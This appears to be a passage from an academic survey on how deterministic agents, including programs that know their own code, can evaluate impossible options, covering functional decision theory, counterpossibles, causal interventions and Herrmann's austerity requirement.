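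Even if we could count them, the result would depend on the background facts. Suppose they include the code of the universe U but nothing about what A returns. In world x the program takes the five and gets a million, which contradicts the code. World v does not contradict the code, so it is closer. Now add A's code and the arithmetic needed to run it. The background facts then imply that the program takes the twenty and that the universe pays 20. World v contradicts both of these facts, but a world where the program takes the five and still gets 20 contradicts only the first, so on a simple count it is closer than v. By the same reasoning, taking the ten would also pay 20, and the agent would value all three bills equally.

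Like an agent that searches for proofs, this agent must therefore hold fixed how payments depend on its output, but not the facts that determine its output. Berto and colleagues can say that context determines which facts to hold fixed, and in conversation it often does, but for a program someone has to specify the context.

Copies of the agent make counterpossibles harder to evaluate. Berto and colleagues accept that one cannot always swap two names for the same thing inside a counterpossible. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, but they deny that if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus. Williamson finds this sensitivity to names implausible in a conditional that is supposed to be about the world. It also causes a practical problem in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Let "A" and "B" be two names for the program that both twins run. In some impossible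 worlds, "A() = defect" is true and "B() = defect" is false. If one of those worlds were nearest, the agent would expect to defect alone and earn 3. The argument for cooperating depends on the two outputs changing together, so an agent that uses impossible worlds needs a further rule to guarantee that they do.

### The formula of functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory depends on conditionals whose antecedents cannot be true. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate why conditional probability is inadequate for evaluating choices using the example of an agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Given that she picks up the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a man nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would have been poorer.

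Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, writes the theory as a formula. A decision situation Δ includes the agent's probabilities P, its options, and a function V, where V(a, s) is the value of doing a in state s. The agent's decision algorithm δ gives each option a number, and the agent takes the option with the highest number. The value of option a is then

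FDT(Δ, a) = Σ P(s ‖ argmaxₓ δ(Δ, x) = a) · V(a, s)

where the sum runs over the states s. The expression after the double bar says that δ gives its highest number to a. P(s ‖ X) is the probability of s on the counterfactual supposition that X, which Kocurek treats for simplicity as the probability that s would be so if X were so.

Causal decision theory uses the same formula, except that the agent supposes only that it does a. In Newcomb's problem, choosing differently now would not change what is in the boxes, so a causal agent takes both. But if the agent's algorithm yielded "take one box", the predictor would probably have foreseen this and filled that box, so functional decision theory recommends taking one. Kocurek prefers causal decision theory but grants functional decision theory's verdicts for the sake of argument.

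In the two-bill case, let the states be the possible payoffs 0, 5 and 10, so that V(a, s) is just s. The program takes the ten, so it is mathematically impossible for its algorithm to rank the five highest. Suppose the program knows this and accepts vacuism. It is then certain of all three conditionals: if its algorithm ranked the five highest, it would get 0; if it did, it would get 5; and if it did, it would get 10. The formula gives the five a value of 1 × 0 + 1 × 5 + 1 × 10 = 15 and the ten a value of 10, so it recommends the five to an agent that takes the ten. The error is that the three "probabilities" add up to 3 instead of 1. If the conditionals are instead evaluated at the nearest impossible world, and the five pays 5 there, the weights are 0, 1 and 0, and the five has a value of 5.

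Yudkowsky and Soares do not say how to find the nearest impossible world. They first write their theory with an operator that turns a logical sentence into a scenario where the sentence is true. It could be used, for example, to work out how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. But they say it isn't clear how to define this operator, and instead assume that the agent already has a graph of what depends on what.

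### Probability on an impossible supposition

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz doubts that an agent's probabilities would still obey the laws of probability after it supposed something impossible. Presumably the agent would still be certain of elementary arithmetic, since otherwise it might not even be sure that 0 is not 1. It would then be certain of both the axioms of arithmetic and a supposition they rule out. The laws of probability don't allow this, because they require giving probability 1 to whatever follows from certainties. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by James Joyce, which derives expected value maximization from conditions on preference and belief, carries over to their theory. Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes that probabilities remain coherent when an agent supposes something.

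Williamson has a similar argument. A supposition should have probability 1 once we have made it, but the probability axioms give every contradiction probability 0. He says that giving up the axioms for the sake of a theory of counterpossibles would be in "the worst methodological taste".

Kocurek's reply keeps the axioms and distinguishes two meanings of the logical words. When theorists state the laws of probability, they use "not" and "and" in the classical way. The agent may use its own "not" and "and" differently, especially while it is supposing something impossible. Write ¬ and ∧ for the agent's words, − and ∩ for the theorist's, and Q for the agent's probabilities after it has supposed A ∧ ¬A. Then

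Q(A ∧ ¬A) = 1, but Q(A ∩ −A) = 0.

We can see how both can hold by treating an impossible world as a list of sentences. A and ¬A can both be on the list, because the theorist treats them as just two entries. But −A means that A is not on the list, and no list both includes and omits A. Q measures sets of lists, so Q(−A) is always 1 − Q(A), as the axioms require.

Schwarz's objection is about the axioms of arithmetic, not an explicit contradiction, and this matters in the two-bill case. The agent supposes A() = 5 and stays certain of the axioms of PA and of its own program text. All of these sentences can be on one list, so Q can give each probability 1 and still be a probability function. But the axioms and the program text entail that A() is not 5, so if "not", "if" and "every" had their classical meanings on that list, A() = 5 would be false. At least one of the agent's logical words must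 therefore have an unusual meaning there.

The agent still needs ordinary logic to value the five. U's code returns 5 if A() = 5, so the agent has to infer U() = 5 from the code and the assumption that A() = 5. That inference is as elementary as the steps in a trace of A's run, which lead to the output 10. The agent has to keep the inference and block at least one of those steps, but Kocurek's distinction doesn't determine which one. Soares and Fallenstein had already asked which laws of logic fail in such a case, and their question remains open.

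The reply therefore answers the objection that the weights in the formula cannot be probabilities, but it does not determine the weights. Q satisfies the axioms whether all its weight is on a payoff of 5 or on a payoff of a million. Joyce's theorem would also have to be restated for these finer objects, which Kocurek does not do. Whether the resulting valuation is hyperintensional again depends on what we count as a world. If the lists are the worlds, "I take the five and get five dollars" and "I take the five and get a million dollars" are true in different worlds and may differ in value in the ordinary way. If only possible worlds count, the two sentences are equivalent, and any difference in their value is hyperintensional.

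### Finding out which counterpossibles hold

Researchers have good methods for inferring causes from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has a comparable method for the dependencies that functional decision theory needs, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of the theory. Schwarz gives an example of what such a method would have to settle. Suppose the theory recommends one act in a first problem and another in a second. The method would have to determine whether an agent can hold the second recommendation fixed when it supposes that the first was different. If it can't, the agent might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

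Kocurek suggests that no single ranking of impossible worlds may be right for every purpose, and that artificial agents could learn which rankings earn them the most in typical situations. Such an agent, like a logical inductor, would have to explore, or it might never test a ranking on which taking the ten yields nothing.

His main answer, which he developed with Ethan Jerzak, is that to suppose something impossible is to consider using words differently. Williamson's paper opens with the supposition that whales are fish, which he takes to be impossible because whales are mammals by nature. But we could use "fish" for any animal that has fins and lives in the sea. Whales would then count as fish and behave exactly as they do now. Kocurek says we evaluate a counterpossible by looking for pairs of an interpretation and a world that make the antecedent true, and checking whether the consequent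 is also true there. People are good at considering other meanings for their words, which would explain how they can know some counterpossibles. Kocurek and Jerzak prove that for a simple language of counterfactuals, this approach and impossible worlds yield the same logic.

The two-bill program takes the ten, so we need an interpretation that makes A() = 5 true. There are at least three candidates.

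- The numeral "5" could mean ten. A() = 5 is then true of what the program actually does, and U() = 5 is true as well, so the agent can say that taking the five would get it "5". But the world hasn't changed, and the agent receives ten dollars in it. If the agent values the money and not the numeral, the two bills are equally good.
- The words for basic arithmetical operations could change their meaning so that a run of A ends in 5. But U's code uses the same operations, so its payments may change too.
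- The name "A" could refer to a different program, one that returns 5, both in the agent's supposition and in U's code. U then returns 5, and the five is worth five dollars.

Only the last candidate reliably gives the right value. Kocurek recognizes that there are a vast number of possible interpretations, that people consider only a few reasonable ones, and that context determines which are reasonable. He concedes that the problem "lingers". In this example, we prefer to reinterpret "A" because we have read U's code and know that the payment depends on what the program returns, not on what the numeral means. But the method was supposed to help us discover that dependency. If the universe also contains a copy of the program under another name, we must decide whether to reinterpret that name too, which requires knowing that it refers to a copy.

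The successful interpretation also pairs the sentence with an ordinary possible world, because the agent could have run a program that returns 5. Kocurek separately argues that most agents can start from this kind of supposition and don't need counterpossibles.

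## Describing the options so that none is impossible

An agent could avoid valuing impossible act sentences by instead valuing nearby sentences that might have been true, such as "the machine's arm moves to the five" or "I run a program that takes the five". An ordinary intensional valuation can rank such sentences. But each act has many nearby sentences, and their values differ, so the agent needs a way to choose between them.

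### Cutting the act loose from its code

Causal decision theory supposes that something sets the act from outside. In the two-bill case, the graph has nodes for the program text, the act and the payoff. One equation sets the act to whatever the program text outputs, and the other sets the payoff to the value of the bill taken. To evaluate taking the five, the agent replaces the first equation with "act = 5", and the second equation then gives a payoff of 5. Doing the same for the ten gives 10. The new equations don't contradict the program text, because they no longer connect the text to the act.

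The agent first needs a graph with a node for its action. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that an accurate description of a machine would contain transistors but no single part called "the action". Some actions may also take more computation than others and overheat the machine. A graph that replaces all the transistors with one node may lose the information needed to predict the overheating.

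The arrows also have to point the right way. *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow* gives the example of a member of the Montague gang who has brawled with the Capulets. If he brawled because he was in the gang, then in the counterfactual made by cutting the arrow into the brawl, he is still a member but never fought. If the brawl was his initiation, he would not have joined without it.

A simpler version needs no graph. The agent reasons from arithmetic and U's code but not from its own program text, so A() is an undefined symbol that stands for either 5 or 10, and U returns the same number. If these two interpretations count as worlds, Jeffrey's formula gives taking the five a value of 5 and taking the ten a value of 10, whatever positive probabilities the agent assigns to them. The spurious proof also fails, because it requires inferring what A returns from what A's search finds,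 and this theory contains nothing about the search.

Within the weakened theory the act sentences are not equivalent, so an intensional valuation can rank them. But the agent has only set its program text aside, and the values now depend on how the remaining code is written. Compare a universe whose program is "return A()" with one whose program is "return 10". If the agent takes the ten, its program text and arithmetic together prove that the two universes have the same output. Without the program text, taking the five is worth 5 in the first universe and 10 in the second. These may well be the right values, since only the first program uses the agent's choice. But the method gets them by treating two provably equal outputs differently, so it now draws the hyperintensional distinction between descriptions of the universe instead of between act sentences.

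A commenter on Jessica Taylor's post *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* defends this kind of editing. To work out what would have happened if a vase had not broken, we should first delete the fact that it broke, along with anything that implies it, and only then add "the vase is not broken" to what we know. This prevents contradictions, but there are often several ways to make the deletions, and they can lead to different probabilities. The commenter accepts this choice as "design freedom". That is reasonable for an engineer who already understands the problem the machine will face, but an agent that has to make the deletions itself, in an unfamiliar universe, needs to know which ones are right.

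### Twins and imperfect copies

The prisoner's dilemma between identical programs shows how much can depend on wording. As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Let A() be the agent's act and B() its twin's, where "B" is a second name for the same program. The agent makes A() an undefined symbol, but it still has to decide how to treat B().

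| Treatment of the twin | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Keep B's program text, from which the theory proves that B defects | 0 | 1 |
| Make B() a second undefined symbol | 0 or 2 | 1 or 3 |
| Write A() wherever B() appears | 2 | 1 |

In the first row, we assume that the twin defects, because a sound theory could not prove that the twin cooperates. The agent would then defect to earn 3, and its twin, running the same program, would defect too. In the second row, the agent needs a probability that the twin cooperates. If it holds this probability fixed, it defects, as a causal reasoner does. Only the third row keeps the link between the two acts, and the agent can write that row only if it already knows that "A" and "B" name the same program.

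A "logical graph" represents this link with an arrow. Soares and Fallenstein draw a node for the algorithm A(), with arrows to both players' acts, which determine the payoff. The agent intervenes on the algorithm's node without changing the arrows below it, so both acts change together, as in the last row of the table.

Both graphs are useful. As Soares and Fallenstein note, a programmer who can alter one agent after the copying but before the game should make it defect, and causal decision theory correctly recommends this. The programmer's change affects only one machine, so the intervention belongs at the node for that machine's act. Soares and Fallenstein think an agent choosing its own act is in a different position, because whatever its algorithm outputs, its twin's algorithm outputs too.

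The link may also be imperfect. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph needs an arrow from A() to the opponent's act and another from a source of randomness. The values are then

cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

so the agent should cooperate. If the opponent matches with probability m, cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth 3 − 2m, so cooperating is better whenever m is above 0.75. Without the arrow from A(), the agent reasons causally again and defects however good the match is.

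It is hard to say when the arrow belongs there. Suppose one opponent runs the agent's program and reverses the result one time in five, while another follows a crude rule of its own that has agreed with the agent in 80% of past games. A change in A()'s output would clearly affect the first opponent, but it is much less clear whether it would affect the second, even though their records are the same. Soares and Fallenstein ask the same question about algorithms that correlate with the agent's without referring to it, and about agents that act on an imperfect model of it. They want an account of how "changing" one logical fact affects another, but don't have one.

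The logical graph is consistent after the intervention only because it leaves out the computation that fixes the value of A(). Whoever draws the graph must also decide whether two descriptions of an algorithm share a node. If "A() = cooperate" and "B() = cooperate" have separate nodes with no arrow between them, the agent can suppose one without the other, even though the sentences are provably equivalent. The graph therefore contains the distinctions that an intensional valuation was supposed to avoid.

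### This function, or whichever function I run

We can also leave the code attached to the act and change what "my algorithm" refers to. Suppose the winning number in a lottery is 7. The number 7 could not have been even, but the winning number could have been, because another number could have won. Philosophers call "7" a rigid designator because it refers to the same thing in every possible world, while "the winning number" is non-rigid.

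Kocurek applies this distinction to functional decision theory, in which an agent supposes that its decision algorithm favours some option. Let δ be a rigid name for the function the agent actually runs, and let δ̂ pick out, in each world, whichever function the agent runs there. If δ doesn't favour the five, then "δ favours the five" is mathematically impossible, but "δ̂ favours the five" is merely false, because the agent could have run a function that does.

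In the three-bill case, there are possible worlds where the agent runs a function that takes the five and others where it runs one that takes the ten. If U works as usual in those worlds, the two acts are worth 5 and 10. The agent then ranks two untaken options without treating any equivalent sentences differently, so this redescription removes the hyperintensional distinction from the valuation.

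Kocurek thinks the non-rigid reading is arguably enough to reach the verdicts that functional decision theorists want, such as taking one box in Newcomb's problem. It also suits people, who rarely know what algorithm they use. Someone unsure which function describes her decisions has to account for that uncertainty when she values her options.

An agent that knows its own source code may be different. Kocurek states a condition, Counterfactual Robustness, under which the two readings give the same values. With the double bar again meaning "on the supposition that", the condition is

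P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ̂ favours a) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ favours a) = 1

The agent is therefore certain that it would still be running δ under either supposition. The collapse follows in three steps, given some modest assumptions.

1. Suppose that δ̂ favours a. The agent is certain that δ̂ is δ, so it can put one name for the other, and it is certain that δ favours a.
2. Suppose instead that δ favours a. By the same substitution, the agent is certain that δ̂ favours a.
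3. Each supposition makes the other certain. Kocurek assumes that two such suppositions give every sentence the same probability, so the agent values the option equally on both readings.

An agent that meets the condition therefore again supposes something impossible, even though it began with a sentence that could have been true. Kocurek thinks the condition may be reasonable for artificial agents with access to their source code. He also mentions people who have learned their decision algorithm through years of therapy or invasive brain scans, and decision theorists so convinced of a theory that they are certain they would follow it whatever it recommended.

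But Kocurek's Counterfactual Robustness requires more than knowledge of one's code. A program can be certain that it runs δ and still suppose that it runs something else, just as I can be certain that it rained this morning and suppose that it didn't. Kocurek notes that the condition conflicts with Nolan's Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, by which a possible supposition leads only to possible worlds. "δ̂ favours the five" is possible, and in any possible world where it is true the agent isn't running δ. An agent that follows Nolan's condition will therefore never satisfy Counterfactual Robustness for an act it doesn't take, however well it knows its own code.

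The choice of description still matters in the twin case. "Whichever function I run favours cooperating" and "whichever function my twin and I both run favours cooperating" are both possible. If we suppose the first, the nearest world may be one where only the agent's function is different and the twin still defects. If we suppose the second, both cooperate. The two sentences are true in different worlds, so an agent can value them differently without breaking any rule, but it needs some reason to evaluate its act by one rather than the other.

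### Source code that depends on the choice

In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Taylor also has the agent suppose that it runs different code, and adds an account of what the agent would have seen. In Taylor's example, a robot learns that its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it simulates A and finds that A outputs X. The robot wants to keep believing that it could have taken Y, but this seems to require a world where A outputs Y.

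Taylor thinks the robot is making a mistake. A policy is a function from what an agent has observed to what it does, and one piece of source code cannot produce two policies. If the robot had taken Y, its policy would have been different, so its code would have been different too, say B, and it would have seen B when it inspected its code. When the robot imagines taking Y after seeing A, it changes its policy but holds fixed an observation that depends on that policy.

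This means giving up the usual assumption that what an agent sees depends only on what it has already done. But the agent can then evaluate Y without a contradiction, even after proving that A outputs X, because that proof is about code it would not have had if it had output Y. Taylor concludes that the agent doesn't need the chicken rule.

A commenter objected that this only moves the difficulty to an earlier point, because code B may contradict the facts about how the programmers wrote the program. Taylor replied that the programmers would have written B, so something earlier would have been different too, and that the difference would eventually trace back to something like the initial conditions or a random event. Such a world is consistent, but it may be very unlike ours. The commenter imagined an agent that has faced the five-and-ten problem many times and always earned 10 by going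 left. A world where its programming makes it go right might be one where the problem hardly ever comes up. Going right might earn 100 there, and in that case the agent will go right.

The commenter developed this into a rough argument that the agent could never settle down. For each number N, the commenter imagined a version of the agent with a built-in exception that makes it go right if, after at least N turns, it has gone right at most 1/N of the time. If one in ten of the worlds that produce such versions is far better than the real one, then by about N = 10, one of these versions will probably live in a very good world. Once the real agent has gone left 90% of the time, that version would go right, so going right looks attractive. The agent goes right until its share of left turns falls below 90%, and then the cycle repeats. The commenter admitted to playing "fast and loose" with how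 such an agent would reason.

Taylor answered that if an agent that only maximizes its reward knows that left is better, a world where it isn't really a maximizer is easier to imagine than one where maximizing leads it to go right. That seems true, but the commenter was worried about usefulness, and the easiest world to imagine can still be a poor guide to how much reward the agent would get here by going right.

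One could keep the imagined world close to ours by making the smallest change to the code, such as adding a special case that outputs Y in this situation and leaves the rest of A alone. Taylor accepts that many such changes are "stupid", and that a troll like the one at the bridge could punish them. The proposal removes impossible suppositions, so the agent no longer needs to tell equivalent ones apart. But many programs take Y, and the value of Y depends on which of them the agent imagines running. Taylor claims only that the theory avoids the obstacle of logical incoherence, not that it is finished.

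### Options that describe nothing

All of these redescriptions contain information about the world besides which act the agent performs. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, argues that ordinary descriptions of acts do too. Suppose you find a berry that is probably a blueberry but may be poisonous. "I eat a blueberry" is a bad description of your option because it rules out poison, which makes the option look safer than it is. Even "I raise my arm" rules out that you have just become paralysed. If "I raise my arm" were one of your options, your wish not to be paralysed would count in favour of raising your arm.

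Schwarz looks for propositions that could serve as options without this defect, and considers several conditions on them.

- **Ability.** The agent can make the proposition true by some decision available to it.
- **Cover.** For anything the agent can bring about, there is an option that would bring it about.
- **Maximality.** No option entails another.
- **Deliberational Certainty.** The agent could rationally become certain of the proposition just by deciding.

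These conditions are hard to satisfy together. Schwarz borrows an example from Jeffrey, in which a marksman can hold his rifle in thousands of slightly different ways. Cover requires an option for each, so the propositions have to be very specific. But the marksman doesn't know the exact forces in his joints and could not become certain of them by deciding, so Deliberational Certainty requires the propositions to be vague. Replacing acts with decisions doesn't help, because "I decide to shoot at the target" doesn't distinguish between the thousands of ways of shooting. He could also be wrong about what he has decided.

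Jeffrey's own solution was to treat an option as an assignment of probabilities. A robot on a slippery floor, for example, might have the option of moving left with probability 0.8 and staying put with probability 0.2. Schwarz thinks this is partly right, but asks where the probabilities come from. They can't be fixed in advance, since the robot should revise them when it learns more about the floor.

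His answer is to add new propositions to the agent's beliefs. Each internal state that can control the agent's behaviour, such as a motor command L, gets a primitive proposition L*. Choosing L* causes L, but L* doesn't describe L or anything else. It is logically independent of every ordinary proposition, and the agent learns from experience what tends to follow it. If the robot moves left 80% of the time when it chooses L*, it can learn to assign probability 0.8 to moving left given L*. The marksman can have thousands of these propositions, and becoming certain of one doesn't rule out anything about the world.

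For the two-bill program, let F* be the primitive option that normally leads to taking the five, and T* the one that normally leads to taking the ten. Neither is impossible, because arithmetic cannot refute a sentence that is logically independent of it. If the agent expects five dollars given F* and ten given T*, it takes the ten.

Schwarz did not design the proposal for an agent that has worked out its own output, and it is not enough for such an agent. Suppose the agent is certain that A() = 10 but still gives F* a probability of 0.01. Conditioning never removes a certainty, so given F* the agent is still certain that A() = 10 and that it will get ten dollars. F* and T* are then both worth 10. If the agent gives F* a probability of zero, conditioning on F* requires dividing by zero, as before.

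To get 5 for F*, the agent must suppose F* in a way that overrides its certainty about the payoff. Schwarz ends by suggesting that his model might explain why people think of their choices as "interventions", which their beliefs about the natural world don't constrain, though he leaves the matter open. An agent could treat F* as an intervention and connect it directly to the arm's movement and the money. It would then value both bills correctly, by much the same method as the causal graph.

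Connecting F* to the sentence A() = 5 as well would bring back the impossible supposition. But if A() is left out, the agent can't use its program text to work out what its twin will do. The agent might have learned from earlier games that the twin cooperates whenever the agent chooses a particular primitive option. In its first game it has no such record, so it has to get the connection between its choice and the twin's from somewhere else.

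Schwarz's propositions are also finer-grained than possible worlds. A point in the agent's enlarged space of possibilities is in effect a world paired with a choice, so the same world can appear twice, once with F* and once with T*. The agent attaches no basic value to these labels, so F* and T* differ in value only because the agent expects different things to follow them. For a deterministic program, those expectations have to come from a rule for supposing that it makes a choice it will not make.

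## Leaving out acts the agent is certain it will not perform

Perhaps an agent doesn't have to value a choice it will not make. If so, it doesn't need a way to suppose that it makes that choice. A program that is certain it will take the ten could leave the five out of its model of the world, and would then have no impossible sentence to value. This policy rejects the first step of the five-step argument, that the agent must rank all its act sentences.

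### Richness and austerity

In *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, Herrmann (2023) builds the policy into an account of agents that see themselves as part of nature. The account sets two requirements for a model of an agent. Richness requires the model to represent everything the agent reasons about, including the agent itself, so that the agent has beliefs and desires about its own acts just as it does about the weather. Austerity requires the model to leave out anything the agent is certain is false. Both requirements depend on the agent's opinions, so if it thinks there may be ghosts, the model must include them even if there aren't any.

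For the same reason, the model can include worlds that are logically impossible. Herrmann's possible worlds are the ones the agent hasn't ruled out, so a program that hasn't yet worked out its output has some worlds where A() = 5 and others where A() = 10. Jeffrey's formula can assign a value to each output. When the program works out that it takes the ten, the worlds where it takes the five are removed from the model, and taking the five no longer has a value. The program never gives different values to two sentences that are true in the same worlds of its model, so by that standard its valuation is always intensional.

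Savage's framework meets neither requirement. Savage wanted to work out a person's probabilities and values from her preferences among acts, which required her to rank every function from states to consequences. Ten states and ten consequences give ten billion such acts. One act might bring nuclear war if it rains tomorrow and peace if it doesn't, and she has to rank it even if she is certain that nothing connects war with rain. Jeffrey objected that she could take this act seriously only by changing her views about the causes of war and weather, and we would then learn nothing from her answer about the views she has now. The framework also fails richness, because it assigns probabilities to states but not to the agent's own acts.

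In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, the agent ranks propositions and their combinations using "and", "or" and "not". It may have to consider "there will be a war or fine weather", but not a device that starts a war if a coin lands heads. This changes which preferences are rational. Suppose someone would rather receive a billion dollars than have fine weather next week. In Savage's theory, she must also prefer a coin toss between war and the billion to a coin toss between war and fine weather. In Jeffrey's theory, she may prefer "war or fine weather" to "war or a billion dollars". Suppose the probabilities and values are as follows, and no two of the events can happen together.

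| Event | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.001 | −1,000 |
| Fine weather | 0.5 | 1 |
| A billion dollars | 0.000001 | 100 |

"War or fine weather" is worth (−1 + 0.5)/0.501, or about −1. "War or a billion dollars" is worth (−1 + 0.0001)/0.001001, or about −999, because if the second sentence is true, there is almost certainly a war.

In Bolker's version of the theory, only the impossible proposition has probability zero. So if the agent becomes certain that it won't take the five, "I take the five" counts as impossible and drops out of the ranking. Bolker defended this by arguing that decision makers won't consider states that seem impossible to them. But an event can have probability zero without being impossible. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, gives the example of tossing a fair coin forever. The proportion of heads approaches one half with probability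 1, but it is still possible that it won't. A model that drops every event of probability zero drops this possibility too. The difference between zero probability and impossibility hardly matters with two bills, since an agent that thinks it might take the five can give that act a positive probability.

### Open alternatives

Several philosophers of free will, including Richard Taylor and Peter van Inwagen, hold that a person who deliberates must assume that nothing has yet determined her choice. On this view, a determinist who deliberates contradicts herself, and so does a program that deliberates while knowing it is deterministic.

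Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, argues that a deliberating agent needs to assume much less. She sees an act as open if she thinks that she would do it if and only if she chose to, and that nothing she believes settles whether she will do it. Kapitan imagines Nadia in an ice-cream shop. Nadia could have chocolate if she chose to, but it gives her a rash, and she believes that this will stop her from choosing it. She therefore doesn't see chocolate as open and doesn't deliberate about it. Suppose an astrologer has also convinced her that the stars have already ruled out one of the other 32 flavours, without telling her which. Kapitan thinks that Nadia can still sensibly deliberate about all 32, because her beliefs don't rule out any particular one. A program with three bills in front of it is in a similar position if it knows that its code rules out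 two of them but doesn't know which two.

Kapitan's condition concerns what the agent takes its beliefs to settle, and agents can overlook what follows from their beliefs. In another of his examples, Mr. Hawkins decides in the morning to take his son bowling at three. At two, having momentarily forgotten this, he deliberates about whether to play golf at three, even though he still believes he will go bowling. Similarly, the program's beliefs include its code and the laws of arithmetic, which together settle its choice, but it can treat all three bills as open until it works out what its code does. After that it has nothing left to deliberate about. Kapitan accepts that an omniscient being could not deliberate at all.

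### Probabilities for one's own acts

Richness requires a deliberating agent to have beliefs about its own acts, and Jeffrey's formula requires those beliefs to be probabilities. Levi and Wolfgang Spohn think an agent should not assign probabilities to the options it is choosing between. Levi concludes that Jeffrey's theory is unacceptable as a logic of decision.

Spohn argues that an agent's probabilities for its own acts play no role in its decision. The agent picks the act it likes best, however likely it is to do so. Levi agrees, and says that such probabilities are useless rather than incoherent. Jeffrey's formula partly supports Spohn and Levi, since an act's probability cancels out unless it is zero.

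Levi also has an argument about betting. Suppose the agent prefers the ten to the five, and we offer it a bet that pays $1 if it takes the ten. It can accept the bet and then take the ten, so it should be willing to pay any price up to $1. If the price it will pay shows how strongly it believes it will take the ten, it is certain that it will. But then it can't regard taking the five as possible, so the ten is its only option. The same would happen in every choice, and a theory of rational choice would never rule out an option, because the agent would already regard the worse options as impossible before it could apply the theory. Levi thinks this defeats the purpose of such a theory, and concludes that the agent should have no probabilities for its options while it deliberates.

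The usual reply is that the bet interferes with what it measures. Suppose the agent is unlikely to take the five, and we offer it a bet with a net gain of $6 if it does. Taking the five is now worth $11, so the agent takes it. The bet has made the act likely, so it is little evidence of how likely the act was before. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz made this reply, and Hájek and Joyce also reject the idea that betting prices reveal an agent's probabilities for its own acts. Herrmann reports that Joyce also limits Levi's argument to, at most, what the agent believes when it has finished deliberating. While it is still deliberating, it may well be unsure what it will do.

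Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, also objects that on Levi's view, people's beliefs would have gaps every time they deliberated, because they would have no probabilities for the acts they were considering. These gaps would cause trouble for the usual definition of conditional probability as a ratio, and for the rule that agents learn by conditioning on their evidence.

Levi can avoid some of this trouble by treating the probability of each payoff given an act as basic, instead of calculating it from the probability of the act. The agent then never has to divide by the probability of taking the five, even when that probability is zero. But Levi also requires every option to be compatible with what the agent is certain of, so once the agent is certain that it will take the ten, the five is no longer an option for it to value.

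Joyce and Hájek disagree with him here too. Hájek says that someone who is certain to choose the red wine is still able to choose the white. Joyce argues that an agent controls its evidence about its own decision, since changing its mind would destroy that evidence. An act may therefore deserve consideration even though the agent is certain it won't perform it. Herrmann objects that such an agent is also certain it won't change its mind, so Joyce has given it a power it is certain it will never use. Austerity excludes such powers. Herrmann accepts that there is then no moment when an agent has finished deliberating and could still do otherwise, and thinks that giving up the idea of such a moment would not change what the agent expects to happen.

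### Regret as a lesson

If Herrmann is right, it is puzzling that people so often say things like "I should have done B". Herrmann suggests that they are usually learning something for later choices. Suppose a woman has to enter room A or room B. One holds $100 and the other holds nothing, but she doesn't know which. She enters A and finds it empty, so she knows the money was in B. She then has to choose between two more rooms, A′ and B′, and so on. Given what she knew, entering A was no mistake. But if she thinks there is an 80% chance that the money will be on the same side next time, B′ is now worth $80 to her and A′ only $20. "I should have gone into B" is a rough way of drawing this conclusion, and it doesn't require her to value an act she can no longer perform.

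This explanation works best when the agent will face similar choices later. Someone who has made a ruinous decision she will never face again may still think she chose wrongly, even though she has no use for the lesson. A deterministic program also has limited use for the lesson, because it can act on what it has learned only if its next input is different, perhaps because its memory now includes the result of the last choice.

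### Certainty that comes too early

A harder case for the policy is an agent that drops an act before comparing it with the others. Suppose a program knows what the five and the ten pay but hasn't compared them, and gives each act a probability of 0.5. It then finds a note in its memory that reads "This program takes the five". A programmer wrote the note about an older version, but the program is certain that notes in its memory are accurate. It therefore becomes certain that it will take the five and drops the ten from its model. The five is the only act left to rank, so the program takes it.

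The program's prediction was correct, and its preferences satisfy all of Bolker's conditions, just as they would if there had never been a ten-dollar bill. An agent with a self-confirming low estimate has a false belief about what the ten would have paid, whereas this program has no belief about it. Nothing in its final model is better than taking the five, so it has made no mistake by that model's standards.

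The program became certain by conditioning correctly on the note, so it followed the rule that an agent changes its probabilities by conditioning on evidence. It would have broken this rule if it had become certain without learning anything. Its trust in the note was unreasonable, but Jeffrey's theory doesn't say which opinions an agent should start with. The decision theorist Brian Skyrms points out that an agent should not be certain what it will do if it thinks further deliberation might change its mind, but the program is certain that further deliberation would make no difference.

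Herrmann's account of control is more useful. An agent regards a set of acts as under its control, roughly, if its probabilities follow its values, so that an act becomes more likely when the agent learns something that makes it more desirable. The note made the program certain to take the five without making the five worth any more. By this test, when the program read the note, it was predicting its choice as it might predict the weather, rather than treating the choice as its own. The account identifies something wrong with the program, but only by looking at how it was before it became certain, and it doesn't imply that the program should have taken the ten.

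Kapitan's Nadia also dropped an option because she was certain that she wouldn't choose it, but her certainty came from what chocolate would do to her. The program's certainty had nothing to do with what the ten would pay. We might therefore let an agent drop an act only after comparing it with the others. This would prevent the program's mistake, because it would find that the ten pays more before ruling it out. But the rule has to be added to the two requirements, and it can conflict with them. An agent that reads its own code might prove what it will do before it has made the comparison. It would then have to ignore the proof for a while or value an act that it knows it won't do.

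Levi's view also leads to the right choice, since it forbids the program, while it is deliberating, to treat the note as settling what it will do. But evidence about one's own future acts is sometimes worth having. Vavova (2016) argues in *Deliberation and Prediction* that Hájek overlooks a deep puzzle about how deliberation and prediction fit together. As Herrmann reports, her example is a runner who is deciding whether to enter a marathon and has evidence that she might give up even if she decides to run. The runner would be foolish to ignore this evidence, but taking it too seriously could make her give up before she has properly considered the race.

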